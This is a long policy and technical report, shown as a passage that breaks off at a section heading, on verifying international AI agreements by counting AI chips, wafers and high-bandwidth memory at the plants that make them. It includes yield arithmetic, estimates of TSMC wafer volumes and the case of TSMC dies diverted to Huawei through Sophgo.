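# Counting AI Chips at the Factory: Monitoring Chip Fabs, High-Bandwidth Memory and Packaging

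## How an AI chip is made and where it can be counted

AI chips are processors for training and running AI models. A few companies make nearly all of them in a few plants, and the chips are then sold to data centres in many countries. Under a proposal called production monitoring, inspectors would count the chips leaving the plants and compare that number with what owners declare. The proposal comes from research on verifying international agreements about AI. A government that accepts limits on its own AI projects would want evidence that a rival has no hidden stock of chips. No international body runs such a count today. Most public knowledge of chip output comes from outside analysts, who estimate it from company accounts and press reports.

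### From silicon disc to server

Nvidia's B300, which began shipping in mid-2025, is a typical recent chip. It starts as a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, in a chip plant (fab) run by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Lithography machines print circuits onto the wafer layer by layer, using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest features. The finished wafer holds dozens of identical rectangular logic dies, which do the computing. The dies go through an electrical test, and then a saw cuts them apart. Some dies fail, so converting a wafer count into a chip count requires an estimate of the share that work.

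SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make memory dies on separate wafers from the logic dies. They then stack the memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic dies fast enough to keep them busy. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 80 on the H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

In advanced packaging, TSMC joins two logic dies and the HBM stacks by setting them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. It calls this process CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a guide to the research organisation's data on chip parts. After this step there is one object to count, the package, which is what "AI chip" normally means. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen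 Huang, was counting dies when he once gave sales of six million for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B300. Those six million dies made three million packages.

After a final test, the package goes onto a board and the board goes into a server. Most Blackwell chips end up in racks of 72. Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its sales estimates that Nvidia sells some servers complete, while firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble others. The number of companies handling the chips therefore grows quickly at this stage.

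Epoch AI uses the timings below to match finished chips to their components. The last row is based on an assumption in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*.

| Stage | Who does it | Timing | What there is to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafer leaves the fab | TSMC | about 10 weeks before sale (range 8–14) | wafers |
| Wafer test and cutting | TSMC and subcontractors | lasts 1–4 weeks | working logic dies |
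| HBM goes into the package | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply it | about 8 weeks before sale (range 8–16) | stacks or gigabytes |
| Packaging, final assembly and test | TSMC and subcontractors | starts about 8 weeks before sale (range 6–10) | finished packages |
| Server assembly and installation | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro and others | about three months from sale to operation | chips in racks |

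A wafer also spends time in the fab before any of these lags begin. Because of the lags, counts at two stages in the same quarter will disagree even if no chip goes missing. Epoch AI assigns roughly 77% of the logic wafers behind a quarter's chip sales to the previous quarter, compared with two thirds of the HBM and packaging. An inspector who compared this quarter's wafers with this quarter's packages would find a gap made up largely of work in progress, and the gap would widen whenever output grew.

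### How few producers there are

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of EUV lithography machines. TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. TSMC also has no rival in CoWoS at comparable scale or yield, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. The memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s. Repeated gluts bankrupted most of them, and the three HBM makers are the main survivors.

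A new fab takes two to four years to build, and sometimes longer, so new producers cannot appear quickly. The few existing producers make chips in more than one country, so a count would need the consent of several governments. TSMC's first plant in Arizona, for example, already makes 4-nanometre chips, the class that includes the B300's logic dies, and TSMC plans five more fabs there.

The stages also differ in how much of their output goes into AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four leading American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) took about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its leading-edge logic. An inspector in a TSMC fab would mostly see processors for phones and computers, whereas nearly everything on a CoWoS line is an AI chip. Packaging is therefore the more natural place to count.

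Some Chinese producers are outside this chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series, and Cambricon is a smaller competitor. The foundry SMIC makes logic dies for Chinese designers, and the memory maker CXMT is China's main hope for domestic HBM. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Huawei's output at about 450,000 chips in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure for 2025 was only 200,000. The paper suggests that the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, since Huawei long relied on logic dies from TSMC and on imported HBM. If so, a count of dies leaving TSMC in those years would have caught many of those that went into Ascend chips. It would catch few now that export controls have tightened, and the fourfold gap between the 2025 estimates shows how little outsiders can see of domestic production in China. The amounts are modest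 for now. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), although that figure leaves out smuggled chips.

### The balance

The accounting idea fits in one line:

chips produced = chips in use + chips in storage + chips retired + unexplained difference

The left side comes from the plants. The first three terms on the right come from owners' declarations, which inspectors can test by visiting, and the last term is the remainder. If plants turned out 1,000,000 chips and owners declared 930,000 in use, 40,000 in storage and 20,000 scrapped, the unexplained difference would be 10,000. Some of that could be miscounting or late paperwork, and some could be diversion to undeclared users. The arithmetic alone cannot distinguish these causes, but it sets an upper limit on how many chips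 could be missing, provided that the production figure is right.

Many chips can be in storage. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 unsold H200s, an upgraded H100, at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI includes that number in its model. A large difference between two counts also does not necessarily mean that anything is wrong with the chips. Epoch AI's model, which divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices, gave 2.54 million Blackwell packages shipped outside China by October 2025, against Huang's three million. Errors in the assumed prices and product mix probably explain this gap of about 15%. Inspectors who counted packages directly would not need prices, and their counts should be much more accurate.

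The equation also assumes that counting began with the first chip ever made. In practice it would begin later, and the chips that already existed (the opening stock) would have to go on the left side too. Output and stock are easy to confuse because both grow so fast. Output is what the plants make in a year or a quarter, while stock is everything made so far, less what owners have retired.

Different chips are usually added up in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on specifications, and real performance can fall short of them or vary with the task. The number of chips and their total computing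 power can also grow at different rates. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of TPUs by Google's supplier Broadcom rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents. A plant can count only the chips themselves, so a useful record would have to include each chip's model.

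Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the 2023 surge in sales, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose both rates settled at 2.5-fold and no one retired any chips. One year after a count began, chips from before the start would make up 1/2.5, or 40%, of all computing power, and after two years they would make up 16%. Starting late therefore does less lasting harm, but only while growth continues, because a treaty that capped production would freeze the old chips' share.

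Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough version of the balance from public data. They report that, of 20.2 million chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a named company and 1.12 million to China, which left 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. They call these units chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the whole Chinese total. On that reading, about a sixth of the world's AI computing power has no clear owner in public sources. Epoch AI had traced much less of the total to specific buildings, as the facilities it had identified housed only 15%.

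### What the count was meant to supply

The idea of counting chips at the fab to verify rules on AI goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Shavit proposed a way for governments to check each other's compliance with rules on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and the chip's owner would keep training records that account for every fingerprint. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and compare their fingerprints with the records.

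Random picking keeps the cost down. If a fraction *q* of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that *s* random picks miss all of them is about (1 − *q*)^*s*. A 90% chance of catching at least one therefore needs

*s* ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *q*),

which comes to 230 picks if one chip in a hundred took part. (Shavit's full formula adds terms for the length of the run and for how often chips save fingerprints.) But the calculation holds only if inspectors pick from a complete list. A chip that is missing from the list has no chance of coming up, and an owner who trained a forbidden model on unlisted chips would pass every inspection. The production count is there to close this hole, because it gives a total against which inspectors can check the list.

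Shavit thought that finding the total "may be relatively straightforward", since in 2023 fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Inspectors would monitor the production lines, then track wafers, dies and packages from holder to holder. If something went missing, the last holder would be responsible for it. Finally, the chip's serial number and its owner's name would go into a shared directory. Shavit worried about the steps after the fab, which seemed less concentrated, but for AI chips this now looks like a smaller problem because TSMC dominates packaging.

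Shavit calculated that, in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the scheme would need 232,000 chip inspections a year to catch any training run of about 10^25 operations. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Ten million such chips equal 30 million H100-equivalents. The real stock probably passed that level during 2026, and the number of inspections rises in proportion to the stock. Shavit conceded that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in circulation and that governments might be unable to locate some of them.

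### Why later proposals start from production

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue against relying on searches for data centres as an alternative to monitoring fabs. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several distant sites, so a state could split its hardware into clusters of 5,000 chips. Such a cluster of H100s draws about 6 megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Over 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI, so inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings with no AI chips, some of which run classified government networks. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 relevant fabs. They would still search for data centres as well, and think searching might suffice if only sites with more than 50,000 chips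 were of concern.

Other work builds on the same preference. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chip production volumes and sales. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would begin monitoring at fabrication. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues write that any verification system must establish, among other things, that there are no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include tracking chip production.

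Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that tracking chips from the fab would still work as AI methods improve and a dangerous project needs less hardware. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. Tracking from the fab has no such threshold, because a chip is recorded whether it is bound for a giant campus or a single rack, although the theft of a small batch in transit would then matter more. They judge only technical feasibility and set aside commercial and sovereignty objections, which could be serious for a company like TSMC whose customers compete with one another. Even on their account, a search for hidden sites is still needed once, when an agreement begins, to find the chips that left the factory before counting started.

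## Counting logic wafers and the chips cut from them

Wafers are easy to count inside a fab. They travel in sealed pods of up to 25, each wafer carries a laser-marked number, and the fab's software logs every step. An inspector with access to those records would know the number of finished wafers almost exactly. To calculate the number of AI chips, the inspector would also need to know how many dies fit on a wafer, how many of those dies work, and how many wafers carry AI designs. Outsiders cannot see the records, so they must also estimate the number of wafers.

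### From one wafer to working dies

The logic dies in large AI chips measure about 800 mm² each, close to the 858 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

dies per wafer ≈ π*d*² / (4*A*) − π*d* / √(2*A*),

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For an 800 mm² die on a 300 mm wafer, this gives 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65. The calculation in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its data on chip components, leaves out the outer 3 mm of the wafer. That lowers the result to about 62, so 63 is a reasonable working figure. A phone processor of 100 mm² would fit on the same wafer about 610 times.

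Some of these dies do not work, because dust and process faults leave tiny defects all over the wafer. If defects fall at random with an average density *D*, the chance that a die has none is

yield = e^(−*AD*).

With one defect per 10 cm², a plausible density for a mature process, an 800 mm² die has 0.8 defects on average and a 45% chance of having none. The chance is 90% for the phone processor. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies clean than the formula predicts. Murphy's formula, a common variant, accounts for this with ((1 − e^(−*AD*)) / *AD*)². It gives 47% for the large die.

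Chip designers get more usable dies than that, because they also sell dies with defects. An AI die consists largely of identical processing blocks, and a defect in one block need not ruin the others. The H100 has 144 such blocks, but Nvidia switches on only 132 in the standard version, so a die with a few defective blocks can still be sold. Suppose that a die can tolerate defects on 55% of its area. The other 45% has 0.36 defects on average, so e^(−0.36), or about 70%, of dies are usable. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50–85% at advanced nodes (generations of manufacturing process, named in nanometres), with lower yields for larger dies.

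Yield therefore depends partly on commercial decisions. Nvidia also sold a version of the H100 with only 114 blocks switched on, and adding a cheaper version like this gives a designer more saleable dies from the same wafers. An inspector could not work out the yield from the defect density alone and would need the electrical test records. A manufacturer could also report good dies as rejects and keep them. At 63 dies per wafer and 70% yield, it would scrap about 19 dies from every wafer. If it reported 70% when the true yield was 75%, it could keep back about three good dies per wafer while still reporting the correct number of wafers.

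Epoch AI's formula runs from finished chips back to wafers:

wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield).

Packaging yield is included because a package that fails takes its logic dies with it. For a chip with two logic dies, such as the B300, the number of dies per wafer has to be halved. With 63 dies, 70% die yield and 97% packaging yield, one wafer gives

63 ÷ 2 × 0.70 × 0.97 ≈ 21.4 packages.

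A million packages would need about 47,000 wafers. A wafer would give 15 packages at a die yield of 50% and 26 at 85%. Someone who knew the exact number of wafers but had to guess the yield could be wrong about the number of chips by more than a quarter.

### Estimating wafers from TSMC's accounts

TSMC publishes the total number of wafers it ships, which was 3.96 million in the fourth quarter of 2025 and 15.02 million in the whole year. It does not break this total down by node, and most of these wafers are older types that no leading AI chip uses. It does publish each node's share of its wafer revenue. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 3 nm accounted for 28% and 5 nm for 35% (TSMC, 2026).

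Outside analysts can divide that revenue by the price of a wafer. TSMC keeps its prices private, so Epoch AI estimates a range of $17,000 to $22,000 for a 3 nm wafer, with a central value of $20,000, and $16,000 to $19,000 for a 5 nm wafer, with a central value of $17,500. The B300's process, which TSMC markets as 4 nm, belongs to the 5 nm family. Epoch AI gives 4 nm wafers a slightly higher range, $16,000 to $20,000, but uses the 5 nm prices for AI chips made on them.

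For 5 nm in the fourth quarter, the calculation is $10.08 billion ÷ $17,500 = 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI then assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, which brings the world total to 640,000. The table shows Epoch AI's results for 2025 next to the research firm SemiAnalysis's separate estimate of TSMC's 3 nm shipments.

| Quarter of 2025 | TSMC 3 nm revenue | TSMC 3 nm wafers (Epoch AI) | TSMC 3 nm wafers (SemiAnalysis) | TSMC 5 nm revenue | TSMC 5 nm wafers (Epoch AI) | World 5 nm wafers (Epoch AI) |
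|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.87bn | 244,000 | 215,000 | $7.74bn | 442,000 | 491,000 |
| Second | $6.03bn | 302,000 | 285,000 | $9.33bn | 533,000 | 592,000 |
| Third | $6.64bn | 332,000 | 300,000 | $10.81bn | 617,000 | 686,000 |
| Fourth | $8.01bn | 400,000 | 385,000 | $10.08bn | 576,000 | 640,000 |

Epoch AI's 3 nm figures are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter. One likely reason is that Epoch AI assumes a fixed price of $20,000 per wafer. TSMC charges different customers different amounts, and the mix of customers and process variants changes from quarter to quarter. If the average price was higher than $20,000, there were fewer wafers than Epoch AI estimates. Averaging over a year would not remove the gap, because it is always in the same direction.

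The price range alone is consistent with anywhere from 531,000 to 630,000 TSMC wafers at 5 nm in the fourth quarter. Rounding in TSMC's report adds more uncertainty. A published share of 35% could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%, which shifts the estimate by up to about 8,200 wafers, or 176,000 two-die packages, in either direction. The percentages are also shares of wafer revenue, not total revenue. Epoch AI's figures imply that wafers made up about 85% of TSMC's revenue that quarter, with the rest coming from packaging, masks and other services. An analyst who applied the 35% to total revenue would therefore overestimate the number of wafers by about 17%.

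The method has become harder to use in 2026 because prices are moving. The 3 nm share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter (TSMC, 2026) to 30% in the second (TSMC, 2026). In the third quarter it reached 33%, while total revenue grew 16.2% to $46.72 billion (黃, 2026). If wafers still made up 85% of revenue and a 3 nm wafer still cost $20,000, TSMC would have shipped about 513,000 of them in the second quarter and 655,000 in the third.

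The second-quarter estimate fits well with TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), which put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month. The estimated 28% jump in the third quarter is hard to believe because the lines were already full. But TechNode also reported that TSMC planned to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year. At $23,000 a wafer, the third-quarter estimate falls to 570,000, so outsiders who missed the price rise would overcount by 85,000 wafers.

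### Why a small error hides many chips

These errors matter more because the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Epoch AI, which made that 10% estimate, has also published one of about 12%. The higher figure assumes that logic dies leave the fab 16 weeks before the chip ships instead of 10, so it compares 2025's chips with wafer output from an earlier period, when output was smaller. Both estimates come to roughly 400,000 wafers for the year. The wafer counts in the table go with the 10% figure.

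An error of 1% in the total is thus as large as 10% of the wafers used for AI. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 1% of the 640,000 5 nm wafers was 6,400 wafers. At 21.4 packages each, they would make about 137,000 two-die packages (98,000 to 166,000, depending on the die yield), enough to fill 27 of the 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart thought a state might hide. The real uncertainty is much larger than 1%. Epoch AI's and SemiAnalysis's counts of 3 nm wafers differ by about as much as the whole AI share.

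Subtracting the known AI chips does not help much either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts every wafer that it cannot assign to the four designers into a row called "Other", which makes up about nine tenths of the logic total. This row includes wafers for companies such as Apple and Qualcomm, unused capacity and modelling errors, as well as AI chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, including Meta, Microsoft, Tesla and Groq. AI chips therefore probably account for a little more than 10% of the logic total, and an undeclared AI design would go unnoticed among the phone processors in "Other".

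AI's share is rising quickly in 2026 because the main AI chip families are moving to 3 nm, including Nvidia's new Rubin generation, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's 10%, because they include the ordinary processors and network chips that go into AI servers and leave out 5 nm. The 5 nm family still includes Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were due to outship Rubins in 2026. If AI's share of a line rises from 10% to 60%, a 1% error in the total wafer count falls from 10% of the AI wafers to 1.7%.

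That reduces the relative error, but each missing wafer still represents the same number of chips. A monitor who counted only total wafers would also miss a change in the mix. Chiam and colleagues calculated that if TSMC moved a quarter of its 3 nm phone wafers to AI, about 109,000 of the 437,000 planned for 2026, it could make roughly 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Memory and packaging would have to keep up.

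The same calculation shows how uncertain the conversion is for a new product. It implies only about six Rubins per wafer, compared with 21 packages in the example above, although both have two large compute dies. Low yields early in production could explain part of the difference, as could the use of some 3 nm wafers for the processors and network chips that go with each Rubin. An inspector who used the wrong rate would be off by a factor of three.

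To free up 3 nm capacity, TSMC has been moving some steps of the process to other fabs, according to Chiam and colleagues, so a monitor who added up the wafers seen at each fab could count some twice. Tracking wafers by serial number would avoid this. The list of nodes also needs updating. TSMC's 2 nm process, which AMD will use for the compute dies of its MI400 series, grew from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third.

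### Telling AI designs from the rest

An inspector inside the fab could determine the mix from the fab's masks and production records. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of circuitry, which the fab prints by shining light through or off the mask. A leading-edge design cannot be made without its own set of several dozen masks, which costs millions of dollars. A list of the mask sets in a fab is therefore close to a list of everything the fab can make. The fab's software already links each batch of wafers to a design and a customer, so inspectors could classify every mask set once and then count the wafers made with it.

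The list would keep growing. In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September that Amazon had recently sent more AI designs to TSMC for production and was getting more 3 nm capacity, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced lines. Each new design would need a classification before its first wafers left the fab.

Die size is the easiest feature to check, since a wafer with 63 large dies looks clearly different from one with 610 small ones. But some server processors and network switches are also very large, and AMD builds its AI chips from several smaller dies. Transistor count helps distinguish an AI chip from a phone processor. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, compared with about 20 billion in a recent iPhone processor. The American export rules that followed the Sophgo case use 30 billion as one of their thresholds. A designer could get below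 any per-die limit by splitting the chip into more dies, so the limit has to apply to the finished package, which the fab may never see.

Inspectors could learn more from the layout. Dies for most large AI chips have wide connections to HBM along their edges, which phone processors lack, and much of their area consists of repeated units for multiplying matrices. But checking this would require inspectors to look at designs that are among the customers' most valuable secrets. The customer's name is much easier to get, because it is on every invoice, but it is the least reliable of these identifiers.

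### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

American export controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, was an ordinary TSMC customer. It is an ally of Bitmain, which supplies cryptocurrency-mining machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. Sophgo ordered a logic die, which TSMC made in large numbers.

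In the autumn of 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyse them, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die made by TSMC. The die matched the one Sophgo had ordered. TSMC stopped its shipments to Sophgo, and in October Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips made at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the same restricted trade list as Huawei.

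The size of the order became public in April 2025 in a Reuters report, republished by Claims Journal as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that most had probably gone to Huawei. Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a fine of that size would require sales of at least $500 million, or about $170 per die. TSMC said it was committed to obeying the law and was cooperating with the investigation.

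No such fine had followed by February 2026. That month the Commerce Department's export-control office, BIS, announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, a chip equipment maker. BIS (2026) called it the second-highest penalty in its history. The highest was the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling hard drives to Huawei.

TSMC must have known how many of these dies it had made, because it had to produce, test and invoice them, but outsiders did not know. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, written soon after the discovery, Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) estimated the leak at "thousands of leading edge wafers", obtained through Sophgo and many other Chinese design firms. They considered this small compared with Huawei's production at SMIC. This first outside estimate was probably several times too low, because three million dies need at least 30,000 wafers,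 even at 100 working dies per wafer, which is more than a wafer of large AI dies can yield.

TSMC's count recorded the right quantity but the wrong customer. Heim argued that the design alone should have warned TSMC not to make the chip for a company based in China, because it was clearly meant for AI and might end up with Huawei. Comparing a production count with owners' declarations could also have exposed the diversion. Inspectors would have classified the design as an AI chip and required Sophgo to show them the chips or name the buyer. If Sophgo could do neither, nearly the whole order would have been unaccounted for, even if no one had ever opened an Ascend chip.

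## Counting high-bandwidth memory

The logic dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo could not run AI models on their own. Huawei's Ascend 910B needs four stacks of HBM beside its one large die, and the 910C needs eight stacks beside two dies. Nearly three million dies therefore needed nearly 12 million stacks, which Huawei also had to buy abroad. The stacks were easier to recognise than the dies because HBM has few uses outside AI chips.

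### From memory wafer to finished stack

An HBM stack is a pile of memory dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. The memory is DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Manufacturers etch thousands of narrow holes into the memory dies and fill them with metal to form vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), that carry signals up and down the pile. They then thin each wafer from the back until the ends of the wires show, test the dies and bond four to sixteen good ones together. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, while SK Hynix heats the whole pile at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, as Zakaria explains in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025). Finally, manufacturers test the finished stacks and scrap any that don't work.

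One bad joint can ruin a whole stack of memory dies, so small losses compound as stacks get taller. If each joint holds with probability *p*, a stack of *n* dies works with probability *p*^*n*. When joints hold 99% of the time, 92% of eight-die stacks work, compared with 89% of twelve-die stacks and 85% of sixteen-die stacks.

An inspector could count output at several of these steps, but memory wafers are a poor choice because the same lines also make ordinary DRAM. The TSV step is much more specific to HBM, although some server memory also uses TSVs. Base dies are better still, since every stack has exactly one. The simplest unit to count is the finished stack after its last test. Inspectors could check that count against the number of base dies, because every base die should end up in a good stack, in scrap or in storage. The industry standard for HBM provides for a serial number stored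 inside each stack, so inspectors could in principle match a stack in a data centre to a factory record.

A million B300s would need roughly 270,000 memory wafers, compared with about 47,000 logic wafers. The memory estimate starts from Epoch AI's standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm for a stack. About 520 memory dies of that size fit on one wafer, by the formula for dies per wafer, which is enough for 43 twelve-die stacks if everything works. At a 70% yield, that falls to about 30 stacks, enough for fewer than four B300s.

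### From stacks to chips

The largest number of chips that a quantity of HBM can supply is

chips ≤ stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip.

A failed package takes its stacks with it, just as it does its logic dies. The table leaves out this loss.

| Chip | Memory type | Stacks | Gigabytes | Chips per million stacks | Chips per 100 million GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 5 | 80 | 200,000 | 1,250,000 |
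| Nvidia H200 | HBM3E | 6 | 141 | 167,000 | 709,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | HBM3E | 8 | 192 | 125,000 | 521,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 8 | 288 | 125,000 | 347,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 8 | 288 | 125,000 | 347,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | HBM3E | 8 | 192 | 125,000 | 521,000 |
| AMD MI455X | HBM4 | 12 | 432 | 83,000 | 231,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | HBM2E | 4 | 64 | 250,000 | 1,563,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 8 | 128 | 125,000 | 781,000 |

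Counting stacks gives a steadier estimate of the number of chips than counting gigabytes. Five of the nine chips use eight stacks, whereas the number of gigabytes per chip varies nearly sevenfold. A record in gigabytes alone would also hide changes in the product mix. Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together, although the H200 has 76% more memory, so Epoch AI had to estimate the split. It fitted a curve to six public clues, in which the H200 rises from about 5% of the pair's shipments in the second quarter of 2024 to 85% three quarters later. An inspector who knew the height and type of each stack would not need to model the split.

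### Why HBM is a good marker, and how outsiders measure it

According to Epoch AI, the four leading American chip designers accounted for 66% of the world's HBM in 2024, about 90% in 2025, and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. At the 2025 share, an error of 1% in the world total equals about 1.1% of the HBM in these designers' chips. For logic wafers, a 1% error in the total was as large as 10% of the wafers used for AI chips.

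HBM sales also leave good records, because the memory maker and the chip designer are separate companies and each enters the sale in its own accounts. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, so both companies have reason to keep those accounts carefully.

Outsiders have only part of these accounts. To estimate the world market in a given quarter, Epoch AI uses

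world HBM revenue = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ that supplier's market share.

Micron sometimes publishes its HBM revenue, while SK Hynix has instead disclosed HBM's share of its DRAM revenue, which was about 30% in the third quarter of 2024 and 40% in the fourth. Combining these disclosures with market shares from the research firm Counterpoint gives estimates of total HBM revenue. The quarterly estimates rise from $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.5 billion in the fourth, dip to $6.5 billion, and reach $11.2 billion at the end of 2025. They add up to about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, in line with Micron's figures for the whole market.

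An estimate of the world total based on one supplier's share is less sensitive to errors in that share when the supplier is larger. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). An error of one percentage point in SK Hynix's share would make the world total wrong by 2%, while the same error in Micron's share would make it wrong by between 5% and 6%.

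Uncertainty about prices is a bigger problem. If buyers spent $35 billion on HBM at $12 a gigabyte, they received 2.9 billion gigabytes, enough for 10.1 million B300s before packaging losses. At $15 a gigabyte, they received enough for only 8.1 million. Epoch AI reduces this error by pricing each generation of HBM separately, but it still has to take the prices from analysts and press reports.

Even the price of ordinary DRAM can distort the estimate. *High-Bandwidth Memory*, an article on gaps in the US export controls, reports that this price rose by about 50% in the last quarter of 2025 (Grunewald and Akula, 2026). Suppose a supplier earns $40 of every $100 in DRAM revenue from HBM. If the price of ordinary DRAM then rises by 50% and shipments stay the same, total revenue rises to $130. An analyst who still assumed a 40% share would put HBM revenue at $52, which is 30% too high.

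The leftover share is the least certain figure and the most important one for finding undeclared chips. Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon look close to those of TrendForce, another research firm. But Epoch AI's add up to 90% of the market and TrendForce's to 95%, so Epoch AI leaves twice as much HBM unassigned. The difference of five percentage points is worth $1.75 billion, which at $12 to $15 a gigabyte would buy the memory for roughly a million Ascend 910Cs.

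### The shortage and HBM4

All three suppliers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. A shortage helps a monitor because few stacks sit unsold at the factory, but it also encourages chip designers to buy early and hold stock. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials at the end of January 2026. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was HBM for AI chips. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, that is enough for 330,000 to 410,000 B300s. A monitor would therefore need to count the stock in designers' warehouses as well as factory output.

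Counts now need to include the next generation, HBM4. Samsung said in July 2026 that it had expanded HBM4 sales and sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E, although most HBM revenue in the second quarter still came from HBM3E, Reuters reported. HBM4 also adds a new place to count, because the fastest versions need a base die made on a logic process rather than a memory line, and memory makers have turned to TSMC for some of these. Monitors could then use TSMC's records to confirm how many stacks a memory maker was able to build. Micron, however, kept a memory-process base die for HBM4 and plans to move to TSMC with HBM4E, according to Zakaria.

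### The rush before the December 2024 controls

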